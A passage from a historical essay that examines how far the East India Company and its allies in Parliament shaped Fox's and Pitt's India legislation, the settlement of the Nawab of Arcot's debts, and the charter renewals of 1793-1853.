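They canvassed the Lords in the first week of December and concluded that the peers would reject the bill if the king clearly showed his disapproval. Robinson also satisfied Pitt that, if this happened, he could put together a majority in the Commons. *The Parliamentary Election of 1784* (1922), an edition of Robinson's papers, dates his detailed forecast of the Commons to about the second week of December, while Fox and North were still in office. Other notes in the collection refer repeatedly to a "change", apparently the dismissal of the coalition.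 So Pitt's friends were already preparing for a new government as well as for the bill's defeat.

George III needed little encouragement. He had accepted the coalition in April with great reluctance and had refused to create any peers for it. Fox had promised a friend the Order of the Bath without the king's explicit agreement, and the king had withheld it. Now he let the peers know, through Lord Temple, that he would regard anyone who voted for the bill as an enemy. He could in theory have let the bill pass both Houses and then refused his assent, but no monarch had done that since 1708.

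By this time the Commons had debated the bill on 27 November and on 1 and 8 December, and had passed it by comfortable majorities. Philips records one division as 217 to 103. The bill therefore had the support of 68% of those voting, very close to Eden's forecast, although more than 200 members did not vote.

The ministers lost twice in the Lords. On 15 December, after the first day of evidence, the opposition moved to postpone the rest of the hearing until the next day and won by eight votes. The vote showed that the government had lost control of the House, though the delay itself hardly mattered. On the 17th the peers debated whether to send the bill to a committee. They refused by 19 votes and then rejected the bill outright. The journal lists more than 130 peers and bishops as present that day, compared with 29 on the 12th. It records the decisions of the 15th and the 17th without the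 numbers, but a printed report of 1783, *An authentic account of the debates in the House of Lords*, included a list of both divisions.

On the 17th, while the Lords were rejecting the bill, a member of the Commons named Baker moved that it was a high crime to report the king's opinion in order to influence votes. The motion passed by 153 votes to 80, and *A full and complete account of the debates* prints the proceedings. The king dismissed the ministers on the 18th. The Lords journal for the 19th lists Lord Gower as president of the Privy Council in place of Lord Stormont, in a new government led by Pitt.

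### How the East India members divided

Philips sorted the 58 East India members of November 1783 by party and by the kind of tie they had to the Company. He then counted those who left Fox soon after the bills appeared. In the December columns below, these deserters appear on the opposing side instead of Fox's.

| | Members | For Fox, November | Against, November | Deserted Fox | For Fox, December | Against, December |
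|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian interest | 31 | 20 | 7 | 6 | 14 | 13 |
| City and Shipping interest | 27 | 21 | 6 | 6 | 15 | 12 |
| Total | 58 | 41 | 13 | 12 | 29 | 25 |

Four members of the Indian interest appear on neither side, which is presumably why Philips says that "at least half" of the East India members supported the bills.

The Company did have some influence. Of the East India members whose position Philips could identify, 76% supported Fox in November, which made them friendlier to the ministry than the House as a whole turned out to be. By December only 54% did, so Fox had lost more than a quarter of his East India supporters, and the losses were the same in both groups. Philips does not say why each man withdrew his support. Some may have feared for their stock or their relatives' careers, and others may have guessed that the coalition would not last.

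Even so, 29 members with money, jobs or family in the Company kept supporting a bill that would have put it under seven outsiders. Most of them probably acted as government supporters. A member who owed his seat to a patron on the ministry's side, or hoped for something from the Treasury, had reasons unrelated to India to stay with Fox.

Their votes could not have stopped the bill in the Commons anyway. Even if all 29 had been in the majority in the division of 217 to 103 and had switched sides, the bill would still have passed by 188 to 132. Defeating it would have required 58 supporters to switch, making the vote 159 to 161. The whole East India interest also numbered 58, but 25 of them already opposed the bill. The Company would have needed every East India member still with Fox and another 29 of the bill's supporters.

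The members who merely held India stock were numerous enough to supply those 29, so a disciplined Company party that included them could perhaps have won, but no such party voted in 1783. Absent members could also have changed the result. A 1784 pamphlet, *A complete and authentic detail of the several debates*, lists the absentees and those who left before a vote.

For now, the case against capture is weaker for the Lords than for the Commons, because Philips's lists cover only the Commons and ten peers could have saved the bill by switching sides on the 17th. A group of peers as large as the one the Spectator counted in 1831 could therefore have decided the vote. The division lists and the Company's stock ledgers could show whether such a group existed in 1783 and how its members voted.

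### What defeated the bill

Nabobs could buy their way into the Commons, but events there do not fit the simplest version of the capture story, in which nabobs in Parliament killed a reform that threatened them. In a 1937 article, Philips wrote that the *Cambridge History of India* was probably wrong to say that "all the Indian interest" had bitterly opposed the bills.

There is a much stronger case that the king, rather than the Company, defeated the bill. Wilkinson's short reference article *India Bill* treats George III's resentment of his ministers, and the pressure he applied through Temple, as the actual cause. The canvass supports this. Robinson, Atkinson and Jenkinson had every reason to count accurately, since a failed attempt would have left the king exposed and Pitt out of office. By the first week of December the Company had been campaigning for about a fortnight, yet their forecast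 still depended on the king making his opposition known. If they had thought the Company's petitions and prints were enough to win the Lords, they would not have needed to involve him.

The Company's campaign may still have mattered. Philips says that the intrigue developed "under cover of the Company's clamour", which seems about right. The king had disliked the coalition since April but had put up with it for eight months. The India Bill gave him an issue on which the City, several corporations and the Company's lawyers were all on his side, and peers who wanted to please him could say they were defending property and charters. The margin in the Lords was only 19, so the king might well have failed without this help. There is no good way to test that, because nobody canvassed the Lords on the assumption that the Company would stay silent.

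Historians also disagree about how seriously to take the fear of patronage. Wilkinson calls it exaggerated. *Fox's Martyrs* notes that remarkably few people outside party circles condemned the king at the time. Richard Watson, the bishop of Llandaff, excused him on the ground that the Commons had attacked the royal prerogative by passing the bill. The article argues that later historians judged the king more harshly because they had forgotten what the bill would have done with Indian patronage. Both views can be right, because people could have believed that the seven commissioners would give Fox a permanent hold on power even if they might never have done so. The Company had good reason to encourage that belief, but it did not choose the commissioners or invent their four-year term.

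Similarly, the coalition's unpopularity probably mattered mainly because it made the king's intervention safer. Many independent members had disliked the alliance between Fox and North from the start, and the list of commissioners seemed to confirm that both men were out for themselves. But the coalition kept control of the Commons, where it still won by almost two to one on the day the Lords rejected the bill. The king would have taken a much greater risk if he had threatened peers to bring down a popular government.

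The Commons was not captured in 1783 under the definition of legislative capture used here, since it passed the bill against the Company's wishes. In the Lords, pressure from the king probably decided the outcome. His interests happened to match the Company's that month, and several of the same people were working for both. Atkinson chaired the stockholders' committee and was one of the three men who canvassed the peers, so it is hard to separate the Company's campaign from Pitt's. But he was helping to put Pitt in power, and Pitt, like Fox, meant to bring the Company under government control.

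The campaign had a clearer effect on Pitt's bill, which came next. Philips says the Company's reaction had shown Pitt that he must on no account interfere with its patronage. By 5 January 1784 Pitt had met the directors twice and the proprietors' committee once to discuss his plan, which left the patronage with the Company.

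## The 1784 election and the payment of the Arcot debts

Pitt introduced his bill in the Commons on 14 January 1784 and stressed that he had the Company's consent. Nine days later the House rejected it by 222 votes to 214. It would have passed if five members of the majority had switched sides. Pitt therefore had good reason to court even a dozen members, and about that many belonged to the Arcot interest, the creditors and agents of the Nawab of Arcot in south India. They claimed that the Nawab owed them millions of pounds, and they wanted the British authorities to make sure he paid.

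### Who won the seats

Members drifted from Fox to Pitt over the next two months, and by the dissolution of 25 March Pitt was sure of winning a general election. Twenty East India members won seats that Robinson had listed as available for money, and at least 14 of them supported Pitt. Some East India men also offered to pay for other candidates. The notes to *The Parliamentary Election of 1784* show that Richard Barwell, who had made a fortune in Bengal, apparently agreed to bring in a second member. A man named Boehm was willing to buy one seat and to spend £1,500 on another. These offers appear in planning papers, which do not prove that anyone paid.

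Twenty-two of the East India members in the old House lost their seats or did not stand. Counting by-elections up to July, the new House had 60 East India members, of whom at least 36 supported Pitt and 14 supported Fox. Fifteen of Pitt's 36 and two of Fox's 14 were sitting for the first time, so Pitt gained a good deal from new members as well as from converts.

The opposition tried to persuade the public that nabobs had carried Pitt into office. The Public Advertiser claimed that a "Bengal Club" had elected 74 members for him, more than all the East India members in the House. The club existed but denied the story. In *The East India Company "Interest" and the English Government, 1783-4*, Philips notes that Barwell is the only East Indian whom Robinson's papers list for as many as two seats.

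Thirty-six members were also only 6% of the House. *British Parliamentary Politics, 1784–1786* describes spectacular displays of public support for the government at the election, and notes that Pitt then lost on four major issues within two years, including parliamentary reform. East India money had clearly not bought him an obedient House. But he was grateful for the help, and he could not have known how little he would need it in the winter before the election, when he was still losing votes by fewer than ten.

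### The Nawab's debts

The Nawab governed the Carnatic, the country around Madras, and owed his position to the Company's army. Burke, in *Mr. Burke's Speech, on the Motion Made for Papers* (1785), says that he lived in an ordinary house in the suburbs of Madras, where he borrowed from the Company's servants and intrigued with them. The first loans carried interest of 30% to 36% a year. The rate later fell to 20%, but whenever the Nawab missed a payment, the lenders added the unpaid interest to the principal. As security he assigned them the land revenue of whole districts. By 1767 he owed £880,000, and Burke doubted that he had ever received £100,000 of it in real money.

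The cavalry loan of 1777 shows how a debt could grow out of very little lending. The Nawab could not pay his cavalry, and three Englishmen named Taylor, Majendie and Call agreed to advance £160,000 so that he could settle the arrears and dismiss the men. According to a letter from the Nawab that Burke read to the Commons, they then said they had no ready money and gave him notes payable in four months. He had to keep the soldiers on, and nearly two years later the lenders still had not paid them in full. Meanwhile, they were collecting revenue from districts he had handed over to them. Burke inferred that they had paid the Nawab with his own money and charged him 12% interest on it.

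The Nawab rarely complained about the private creditors because they were useful to him. He also owed large sums to the Company, and he could hold off its demands by insisting that the private debts were just. The creditors had votes in the Court of Proprietors and friends in London. Both sides could therefore agree on a high figure for the private debts, which the cultivators of the Carnatic would have to pay through their taxes.

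An inquiry would have threatened this arrangement. The creditors would have had to show how much they had really lent and why they had ignored the Company's orders forbidding such loans, which had been in force since 1714. In 1781 their own agents were willing to give up a quarter of the principal on much of the debt, and all future interest, in return for a settlement. The creditors had most to fear from an inquiry into the largest of the three loans.

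| Loan | Original amount | Directors' position, October 1784 | Interest the Board of Control allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidated loan of 1767 | £880,000 | Pay | 10% |
| Cavalry loan of 1777 | £160,000 | Pay | 12% |
| Consolidated loan of 1777 | About £2,400,000 | Investigate first | 12% to November 1781, then 6% |

Paul Benfield was the best-known creditor. His London agent, Richard Atkinson, had helped canvass the Lords against Fox's bill. James Macpherson, the Nawab's agent and a member of Parliament, followed Atkinson from the coalition to Pitt in December 1783. In November 1783, about 14 Arcot creditors sat in the Commons, of whom 11 supported Fox and two supported Pitt. By July 1784 there were at least 14, of whom 11 supported Pitt and three opposed him.

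The creditors' swing to Pitt came partly from a change in membership. Seven of the 14 creditors were new to Parliament, and six of those seven supported Pitt, so at most five sitting creditors can have switched to him. East India members with no stake in the debts also moved toward Pitt. About 69% of those whose party is known supported him after the election, compared with 79% of the creditors. In a group of 14, that is a difference of one or two men, so the swing by itself is poor evidence of a special deal.

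Some creditors also had a reason to leave Fox regardless of any promise from Pitt. Fox's bill would have forbidden British subjects to take assignments of land revenue, which were the creditors' main security. Pitt's Act did not include that ban.

### What the Company gained from Pitt's Act

After the election the directors dealt with Pitt more boldly than they had in January. They sent him a statement drawn up by Atkinson that put the Company's cash at £1,310,000, and they asked to see his new bill in detail. Early in June they received a draft, almost certainly by Henry Dundas, and returned it with criticisms.

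One clause gave the new Board power to "superintend, direct and control" the government of British India. The directors wanted to remove the word "direct" because it seemed to let the Board start measures of its own as well as correct theirs. Dundas refused to remove it, or to soften a clause that let the Board write orders itself if the directors were slow to submit a draft. He agreed that secret orders about war and peace should go through the directors, but the Act replaced their proposed "Secret Court" with a committee of three, which ministers could manage more easily than all 24 directors.

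Pitt introduced the bill on 6 July with a speech that played down the Board's power in one passage and described it as extensive in another. Philip Francis, an old enemy of Warren Hastings who had just entered the House as a supporter of Fox, said that every principle in the bill came with an exception that defeated it. The bill passed easily. Pitt's majority that month was so large that the tellers once misreported a vote by 20 or more as a joke, and the House laughed.

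Under the Act, the Board supervised the Company's civil and military government and its revenue. The directors kept their patronage and the management of trade. They also kept the right to appoint the governor-general and the governors of Madras and Bombay, subject to the king's approval, although in January Pitt had wanted the Crown to make these appointments. If the directors thought the Board had exceeded its powers, they could appeal to the Privy Council, but all six Board members were also privy councillors. A paper of comments on the bill, possibly by Atkinson, warned that so much interference would reduce the directors "to mere clerks".

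The Company therefore got better terms in July than in January, although Pitt had become much stronger in the meantime. Philips explains this partly by Pitt's failure to win control of the Court of Directors that April and partly by his wish not to offend the 36 East India members who had supported him. *The East India Company “Interest” and the English Government, 1783-4* records that the concessions annoyed the country gentlemen, who also supported Pitt. Pitt conceded patronage and trade but kept for ministers the final say on how the Company governed India.

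### The payment

The Act also told the directors to investigate the origin and justice of the Nawab's debts and to provide for paying those that proved genuine. Where the papers in London were not enough, they were to have the Madras government complete the inquiry. In June the directors, influenced by Atkinson and the veteran director Laurence Sulivan, had asked Dundas to drop this clause, arguing that an inquiry was useless as long as the Nawab declared all his debts just. Dundas kept it because dropping it would have given Fox and Burke an obvious reason to suspect favouritism. But he had also shown the draft to John Call, the creditors' most active agent, and discussed the clause with him. Call had just entered Parliament as a supporter of Pitt.

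Once the Act had passed, the agents asked the directors for payment without conditions. Atkinson proposed that the Court agree, but this time Sulivan deserted him and the Court refused. The directors put the three debts at £2,945,600 with compound interest. The consolidated loan of 1777 made up £2,465,680 of that, or 84%, and the directors said they had never been able to trace its origin. They drafted orders for Madras to examine the debts and pay only those that appeared legal.

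The Board first considered this draft on 23 September. It heard Call and another agent, and on 8 October it decided to acknowledge all the debts and to set aside £480,000 a year from the Nawab's revenues to pay them. It divided the loans into three classes, as Call had privately suggested to Pitt on 20 April, more than two months before the bill reached the Commons. The directors accepted the two smaller loans but still demanded an inquiry into the third, in which Benfield and Call's brother held the largest shares. Dundas admitted that its origin was obscure but said it was inexpedient to "keep the subject longer afloat". The directors signed the amended despatch against their recorded opinion, and it went to India.

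The despatch, which Burke printed with his speech, set an order of payment that is hard to defend. The Board called the justice of the 1767 loan and the 1777 cavalry loan "clear and indisputable", and said that the other 1777 loan stood on "a less favorable footing". Yet interest on both 1777 loans came out of the fund first. Half of the remainder went to the Company, which had its own claim on the Nawab, and half to the holders of the 1767 loan.

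The money came from the Carnatic, which had recently suffered an invasion and a famine. Burke thought it might yield £1.2 million a year if it recovered fully. The Nawab owed the Company £340,000 of that in subsidy and rent, and the debt fund would take more than half of the rest.

The creditors had received everything due under the plan by 1804, but by then new claims of nearly £30 million had appeared. This time the claims were investigated, and only about £1.5 million proved valid. According to Hansard's *Commons Chamber* report for 16 April 1806, the Company and the creditors had agreed on three commissioners to hear the claims, and Parliament was considering a bill to let them take evidence on oath, with penalties for perjury. Francis complained in the debate that the more of these claims were paid, the more there seemed to be.

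This result undermines the Board's argument that an unlimited investigation was unlikely to do much good. It doesn't show that only one-twentieth of the 1777 loan was genuine, because the later claims were for different debts. The settlement of 1784 may also have encouraged people to invent claims, even though the Board had renewed the ban on such loans.

### Burke's speech

On 28 February 1785 Fox asked the Commons to call for the directors' letters and orders on the debts. Burke, who spoke last, argued that the Act had given the inquiry to the directors by name, so the Board had no right to take it over, let alone abandon it.

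Burke then accused ministers of rewarding help they had received in the election. He said Atkinson had kept a kind of public office from which he managed the general election for the government, and was also Benfield's attorney. Burke put Benfield's share of the 1777 loan at £400,000. Four years' interest at 12% raised this to £592,000, and 6% on that sum gave Benfield £35,520 a year. Burke did not accuse ministers of taking any of the money. He admitted that his evidence was circumstantial, but said secret dealings could be traced only that way.

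Dundas had defended the settlement earlier in the debate. By Burke's account, Dundas accepted that some claims might be false, but argued that the creditors would expose one another's frauds because the fund might not be big enough to pay them all. The despatch allowed the Nawab or a rival creditor to object to claims under the 1777 loan. Burke answered that the Nawab would never object and that nobody else could search the Nawab's accounts. Small investors who had put their savings into the loan depended on the large creditors and could hardly denounce them. Burke thought the government should have required each claimant to prove that he had lent the money.

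Dundas made a better argument in the despatch, where he pointed out that many bonds had passed to people who had known nothing of the original transactions. An inquiry might have punished them for other people's frauds. This is a reason to treat later buyers gently, but the Board did not try to find out who they were.

The House refused the papers by 164 votes to 69. Even if all 36 of Pitt's East India supporters voted with the government, they did not decide the result, because Fox would still have lost by 128 to 105 had they switched sides. Liberty Fund's *Burke and the American Revolution* says that no one listened to the speech or seemed to understand it, and that the lawyer Thomas Erskine slept through it. The papers came out anyway, because one of the directors, perhaps Sulivan, secretly gave them to a publisher.

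### Was there a bargain?

Philips concluded, partly from private letters, that Dundas had promised the creditors a settlement without a preliminary investigation in return for their support at the election. On 24 September 1784, the day after the Board first discussed the directors' draft, Lord Sydney wrote to Pitt that avarice and villainy were behind "this base work", but that he was sure Pitt had no part in it. Sydney was the Board's formal president and had opposed indiscriminate payment in the cabinet. His letter doesn't name the debts, although its date is consistent with that subject, and he also resented Dundas for taking over the Board's business.

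Lord Cornwallis, then governor-general, wrote to Dundas in 1788 that he had agreed to pay "fraudulent and infamous claims" only because he "could not help it". Dundas wrote in 1802 of debts that the Board had been obliged to confirm. Both letters suggest that Dundas had acted under pressure, and they are hard to reconcile with his claim in 1784 that payment was simply good policy. But neither man explains in them where the pressure came from. It may have been a promise made before the election, or the fear of losing the creditors' support after it. Or Dundas may have meant only that he could see no practical way to sort the claims while the Nawab admitted all of them.

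The directors' motives for resisting also seem to have been mixed. They had called an inquiry useless in June but insisted on one by October. In between, Sulivan had decided to abandon Atkinson, whom he blamed for his own failure to become chairman that spring. Nathaniel Smith, the chairman, had long disliked the Arcot interest, and the Company was competing with the creditors for the same revenue. But the Act did require the inquiry the directors were asking for.

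Burke had even more reason to attack. He had lost office with the coalition and had drafted much of the bill that Pitt's Act replaced. His kinsman and close friend William Burke had been an agent of the Rajah of Tanjore, whose country the Nawab had twice plundered with the help of the Company's servants. Burke was also an old friend of Lord Macartney, the governor of Madras and an enemy of the Nawab. (A speaker in the 1806 debate said that Macartney had refused £30,000 that the Nawab offered him as a customary present within about a day of his arrival.) When Dundas hinted that his critics were acting like paid agents, Burke flatly denied it. Burke's interests are a good reason to distrust his estimates of the debts and his account of Atkinson's election office, but they do not affect the wording of the Act, the directors' protest or Call's letter of 20 April, which Philips found among Pitt's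 papers.

These documents make it very likely that the Board deliberately favoured the creditors. It consulted their agents, adopted their classification of the debts and overruled the only body that wanted to check the largest claim. The evidence for a promise before the election is weaker. Nobody has produced a letter offering votes in exchange for payment, and Dundas could have rewarded useful allies afterwards without a prior agreement.

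Whether or not there was a promise, this case comes closer to capture than the defeat of Fox's bill did. Parliament had decided in Pitt's Act that an inquiry should come before payment, so its wishes were on record. The creditors avoided the inquiry by winning over the Board of Control, and the Commons then declined to investigate the Board's decision. The Company itself lost out, because Benfield was paid before it was.

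## How far the East India interest delayed reform

The Arcot creditors got round a law that Parliament had already passed. The Company more often had to deal with a Parliament that was still deciding what to do, as it did repeatedly between 1767 and 1858. It lost quickly on some questions. In 1784, a year after Fox had tried to take control of the Company, ministers gained the final say over how it governed India. But it kept its monopoly of trade with India until 1813 and with China until 1833, and its directors chose India's civil servants until 1853.

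### The inquiry of 1767

The Company had bought its monopoly from the state in instalments. *Memoir on the Affairs of the East-India Company* (1830), an anonymous work that favours the Company, records that in 1730 the Company gave the state £200,000 and accepted less interest on an old loan, in return for a monopoly until 1766. In 1744 it lent the government another £1 million and gained an extension to 1780. Parliament could not have ended the monopoly before 1780 without breaking a bargain for which the state had already taken the money.

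William Pitt the Elder, Earl of Chatham and father of the Pitt of 1784, became prime minister in 1766, soon after the Company acquired the revenues of Bengal. According to the Journal of the American Revolution's *The East India Company and Parliament’s “Fateful Decision” of 1767* (2019), he called this money "a kind of gift from heaven" and hoped to use it to balance the national budget. He also wanted an inquiry into the Company's dividends and the corruption of its servants, and considered opening the Indian trade to other British merchants.

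The Commons voted for an inquiry by 129 to 76. The Company asked ministers for another 37 years of monopoly, and they refused. Its stockholders then raised their own dividend to 12.5%, against the advice of both the directors and the ministers, and the talks broke down. Members of Parliament argued over whether the Crown or the Company owned the conquered territory, but the House was reluctant to decide. The Acts of 1767 temporarily limited the dividend to 10% and required people to hold stock for six months before they could vote at the India House. They also left the territory with the Company for two years in return for £400,000 a year, and in 1769 Parliament renewed that arrangement for another five years.

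Chatham achieved very little of his wider aims, but the Treasury got its money. The payments gave ministers a reason of their own to leave the Company in charge, so it is hard to blame the delay on the Company's supporters in the House. The stockholders petitioned unsuccessfully in 1768 against a further limit on their dividends.

### The Regulating Act and the votes on Clive

By the end of 1772 the Company had paid £1.8 million under this agreement and could not keep up the payments. It had also been trying to reform itself before Parliament reformed it. In 1769 it sent three supervisors to India, but their ship disappeared on the way. In the spring of 1772 Laurence Sulivan brought a bill into the Commons to regulate the Company's servants, but it got no further than its second reading. That autumn the directors prepared to send a second group of supervisors, and Parliament passed an Act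 to stop them. George Dempster, a member of Parliament and a Company director, argued unsuccessfully in the Commons that the directors had done everything in their power and that the worst offenders had protectors too strong for the Company to challenge.

The Regulating Act of 1773 set up a governor-general and council, banned Company officers from taking presents from Indian princes, and made the directors send ministers copies of letters from India about revenue and government within 14 days. It also raised the stockholding needed to vote at the India House to £1,000, held for a year. The Company and the City of London petitioned against the Act, and 14 peers recorded protests, but it passed.

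Lord North did not try to take over the territory. He told the Commons that the Company ought to keep it, "if not from right, at least from policy", as long as it governed better than before. UK Parliament gives the price of this lease as £40,000 every two years. That figure is hard to reconcile with the resolutions printed in the *Memoir on the Affairs of the East-India Company*, under which the state gave up its share of the revenue until the Company had repaid its loan.

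The Commons was also considering what to do about Robert Clive, the victor of Plassey and a member of the House. On 10 May 1773 General John Burgoyne, who led one of its inquiries, proposed three resolutions, and the House agreed to all of them. They declared that everything won by military force or by treaty belonged to the state, that officials could not lawfully keep it for themselves, and that some in Bengal had taken very large sums. According to Thomas Babington Macaulay's *Critical and Historical Essays*, members then resolved that Clive had used his command to obtain large sums from Mir Jafar, the ruler he had helped to put in power. But they used a procedural vote to avoid deciding whether he had abused his position, and then agreed without a division that he had done his country "great and meritorious services".

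Macaulay thought the result did the House credit. It was lenient, since the Commons had declared the practice illegal and then let Clive, its most famous practitioner, keep the money. But Clive had many enemies at the India House, including Company servants whose profits he had tried to limit. His escape is therefore weak evidence that East India members were protecting one of their own. Gratitude for his victories probably explains more of the leniency.

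### How the monopoly survived in 1793

The Company's monopoly came up for renewal again in 1793, and this time Henry Dundas wanted to loosen it. Manufacturers in Manchester, Paisley and Exeter, merchants in Glasgow and Liverpool, and owners of Cornish copper mines were demanding access to Indian markets. Dundas was willing to leave imports from India with the Company, but he leaned towards letting anyone export British goods there, provided they used the Company's ships.

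The directors appointed a committee of six to study the question. It quickly produced five reports, arguing that Indians would not buy many more British goods and that independent traders would cause trouble for the government in India. Philips found that most of the statistics in the reports were estimates. The Company's own exports to the East had just risen from £650,000 to £1 million in five years, which suggested that the market could grow. Dundas accepted the reports anyway and promised to leave the export trade with the Company.

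David Scott, a director who was close to Dundas, then gave him a report from private merchants. It showed that foreigners were secretly trading about 10,000 tons a year with Bengal, much of it financed by Company servants who wanted to send their fortunes home. Dundas realised that the directors had misled him and that British merchants could have had this business. He sent them an angry letter threatening to open the export trade unless they accepted his terms at once, and Francis Baring, the chairman, agreed. Private traders got 3,000 tons of space a year on the Company's ships. Baring had been willing to offer 6,400, but Dundas had told him that 3,000 would be enough to quieten the manufacturers.

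The Company kept its monopoly for another twenty years because Dundas, the minister responsible, relied on it for his facts. He was also running the war with France, which had broken out early in the negotiations, and he wanted to settle the India question quickly. Votes in the Commons had almost nothing to do with the outcome. Very few members attended the debate, and Pitt remarked that the bill had passed with a quietness "unexampled in the annals of Parliament". In return for the monopoly, the Company promised the state £500,000 a year, but it made the payment only once.

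The delay may not have cost British merchants much. Philips points out that French privateers captured many private ships in Eastern waters during the war, while the Company's large vessels sailed in convoy.

### How the Company lost its trade

The directors were in a much weaker position when the charter next came up for renewal. On 9 April 1812 they chose a committee to negotiate with the government, and on the same day the Company had to ask it for a loan of £2.5 million. Liverpool merchants had meanwhile organised a campaign by the outports, the ports other than London. They set up an office in Pall Mall, published pamphlets and encouraged towns to petition Parliament, which received more than 130 petitions that year. London's merchants had also wanted open trade, but they sided with the Company when they saw that the outports meant to bring Indian goods directly to their own docks.

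The directors called 51 witnesses before the Commons in the spring of 1813, and most of them said that trade with India could not grow much. Philips says that neither ministers nor members took any notice. When the directors forced a vote on opening the Indian trade, they got 43 votes and lost by 88. The House had about 86 East India members that May, so at least half of them did not support the Company. The opposition party left the chamber rather than vote for the Company.

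Sales of private traders' goods in London rose from £2.6 million in 1812–13 to £4.6 million two years later. The approach of peace must have helped, but the witnesses had clearly been wrong. The merchants who had beaten the Company then used their political influence to raise British duties on Indian cotton and silk, and to prevent equivalent duties on the goods they sent to India. This harmed Indian manufacturers, whom the directors had tried to protect.

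The Company kept its monopoly of the China trade because ministers had good reasons not to end it. Sir George Staunton, who had worked for the Company at Canton, warned them that the Chinese government would resist any change. The trade also paid the Company's dividends and its expenses in London. After 1814 it made more than £1 million a year, some of which covered deficits in India. To end the monopoly, ministers first had to find that money elsewhere, which spending cuts in India had made possible by 1830.

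In 1825 the directors, expecting their monopoly to end, decided that contracts for their China ships should run only until 1834. When the outports revived their campaign, Parliament received 257 petitions in 1829–30, about twice as many as in 1812–13. Charles Grant, now head of the Board of Control and son of the director of the same name, told the Company to give up all its trade. He offered the stockholders a guaranteed dividend of 10.5%, paid from Indian revenues, and they accepted with hardly any protest.

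Grant also wanted to let the king veto the recall of a governor-general and to reduce the number of directors. The directors had nearly given way on these points too when the Board softened in the spring of 1833. Philips thinks this was probably because Grant hoped to become governor-general himself and wanted his brother Robert to be governor of Bombay, while his colleague Macaulay wanted a seat on the governor-general's council. All three needed the directors' help. Grant began opening his letters to them with "My dear Sirs" instead of "Dear Sirs", and in May he dropped both demands. Robert Grant and Macaulay got their posts, but Charles Grant did not. Nobody has found an explicit bargain, and ministers may also have wanted to finish the business quickly, but the directors were able to help the men who were deciding their future.

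The Company continued to govern India for another twenty years. According to Philips, one of the cabinet's strongest motives for allowing this was to avoid a debate over who should have the patronage. Fear over the same question had helped to defeat Fox's bill fifty years earlier.

### The examination that Parliament voted for

Lord Grenville, a former prime minister, argued in 1813 that the government of India should be separated from trade and rest openly on the authority of the Crown. He complained that ministers always preserved the Company to stop any one party from gaining its patronage, and he proposed choosing civil servants by public examination instead. Several members took up the idea of examinations in 1833, and Macaulay devised a compromise for the new charter. The directors would nominate four candidates for every vacancy, and an examination would select one. Those selected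 would spend three years at Haileybury, the Company's college, and take a second examination to settle their seniority. Parliament passed the plan into law.

Having to nominate four candidates for each place would have made the directors' patronage much less valuable. With about 40 places to fill each year, they would have had to find 160 candidates and disappoint 120 of them. A director who had been able to promise a friend's son a career could have promised him only a one in four chance, on average.

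The directors said they could not carry out the plan with Haileybury as it was, and asked ministers to close the college. They had reason to complain. Philips thinks the college was inefficient, and the rules on age were muddled. A man could enter at 22, but he would be too old for an appointment by the time he finished the course.

Parliament could have corrected the rules, but the scheme soon lost its defenders, as Macaulay sailed for India and Grant left office in 1834. Lord Ellenborough, who replaced Grant, thought the scheme clumsy and distrusted selection by examination, so he did not put it into effect. His successor, John Hobhouse, obtained an Act in 1837 that made the scheme optional for the Board, and promptly told the directors that he did not intend to use it. The directors stopped complaining about Haileybury and kept their patronage until 1853. Philips concludes that, with the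 Board's help, they had "cleverly and quietly cheated Parliament".

This is the best, though imperfect, case of legislative capture in the history of the charter acts. The directors had an obvious stake in the outcome and direct access to the ministers, and Parliament's vote of 1833 shows what it wanted before the directors intervened. But Parliament also passed the Act of 1837, and Philips does not say whether members understood that the Board would never use its new power. Ellenborough had his own objections to his political opponents' scheme. The directors may have needed only to encourage him, and then to persuade Hobhouse that the old system was less trouble.

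The Arcot creditors had used much the same method when they won over the Board of Control instead of trying to change the law.

### What came late

The charter act of 1853 opened the civil service to competition, and in 1858, after a rebellion across northern India, Parliament transferred the government of India from the Company to the Crown. By then ministers had controlled Indian policy for more than seventy years, so the change was smaller than it looked. The table below gives the time between an early proposal by a minister or former minister and the law that enacted it.

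| Change | Early proposal | Law | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government control of Indian policy | Fox, 1783 | 1784 | 1 year |
| Open trade with India | Dundas, 1791 (exports only) | 1813 | 22 years |
| Open trade with China | Buckinghamshire, 1812 | 1833 | 21 years |
| Examinations for the civil service | Grenville, 1813 | 1853 | 40 years |
| Direct government by the Crown | Grenville, 1813 | 1858 | 45 years |

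The Company caused only part of these delays. Lord Buckinghamshire, for example, who ran the Board of Control in 1812, gave up his idea of opening the China trade after talking to Staunton. On examinations, the directors are much easier to blame for the twenty years of delay after Parliament's vote than for the twenty before it.

### Did the number of members matter?

Philips argued that the strength and independence of the Court of Directors varied in proportion to the number of East India members in Parliament. The extremes support his argument. The interest was largest between 1802 and 1806, when the directors won their greatest victories over ministers and forced their foreign policy on the governments in India, and smallest in the early 1830s, when they surrendered.

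Between those extremes the pattern is much weaker. The interest was almost exactly the same size in 1830 as in 1784, when the directors had won concessions from Pitt. Yet by 1830 one director described himself and his colleagues as "mere unreflecting automata", at least on foreign policy. In 1813 the interest had about 86 members, over 40% more than in 1784, but the Company still lost its monopoly on trade with India. The directors escaped the examination law when the interest was close to its smallest.

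The Company's decline was a cause of the fall in the number of East India members as well as a result of it. Philips himself says that the Company's London supporters in Parliament declined along with the power and reputation of the India House. Bankers and shipowners had less reason to seek a seat or a directorship once the Company seemed about to lose its trade.

Other causes better explain particular episodes. Four men led governments between 1801 and 1807, and ministers who were unsure of their majorities had more to fear from a hundred East India members than Pitt did in 1784. In 1812 the Company was weak mainly because it was short of money, and Philips attributes the shortage to the large Indian debts that creditors had transferred to London for payment. War made ministers want to settle the charters of 1793 and 1813 quickly, which usually meant leaving most things unchanged.

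Most members of Parliament also took little interest in India. After 1807 they stopped holding even their annual debate on its finances. Attendance rarely exceeded 100 at the charter debates of 1813, or 150 at those of 1833. When a director presented the Company's petition in 1833, half the members in the chamber walked out. According to *Mapping the State*, speakers in the Parliament of 1830–31 mentioned the East India interest about once every 19 days and the West India interest, which defended the slave plantations of the Caribbean, about once a day.

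Ministers and the Company's chairmen had usually settled matters before the House met, so a small, determined group had less chance to use this indifference to control the House. They drew up all three charter bills, in 1793, 1813 and 1833, before Parliament saw them. Members knew so little about the result that in 1853 they were still arguing over whether the Board or the directors really governed India. The directors' knowledge and access to the Board therefore probably helped them more than the number of their friends in the Commons, although a minister who expected trouble from those friends had more reason to listen to the directors.

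### The directors and conquest

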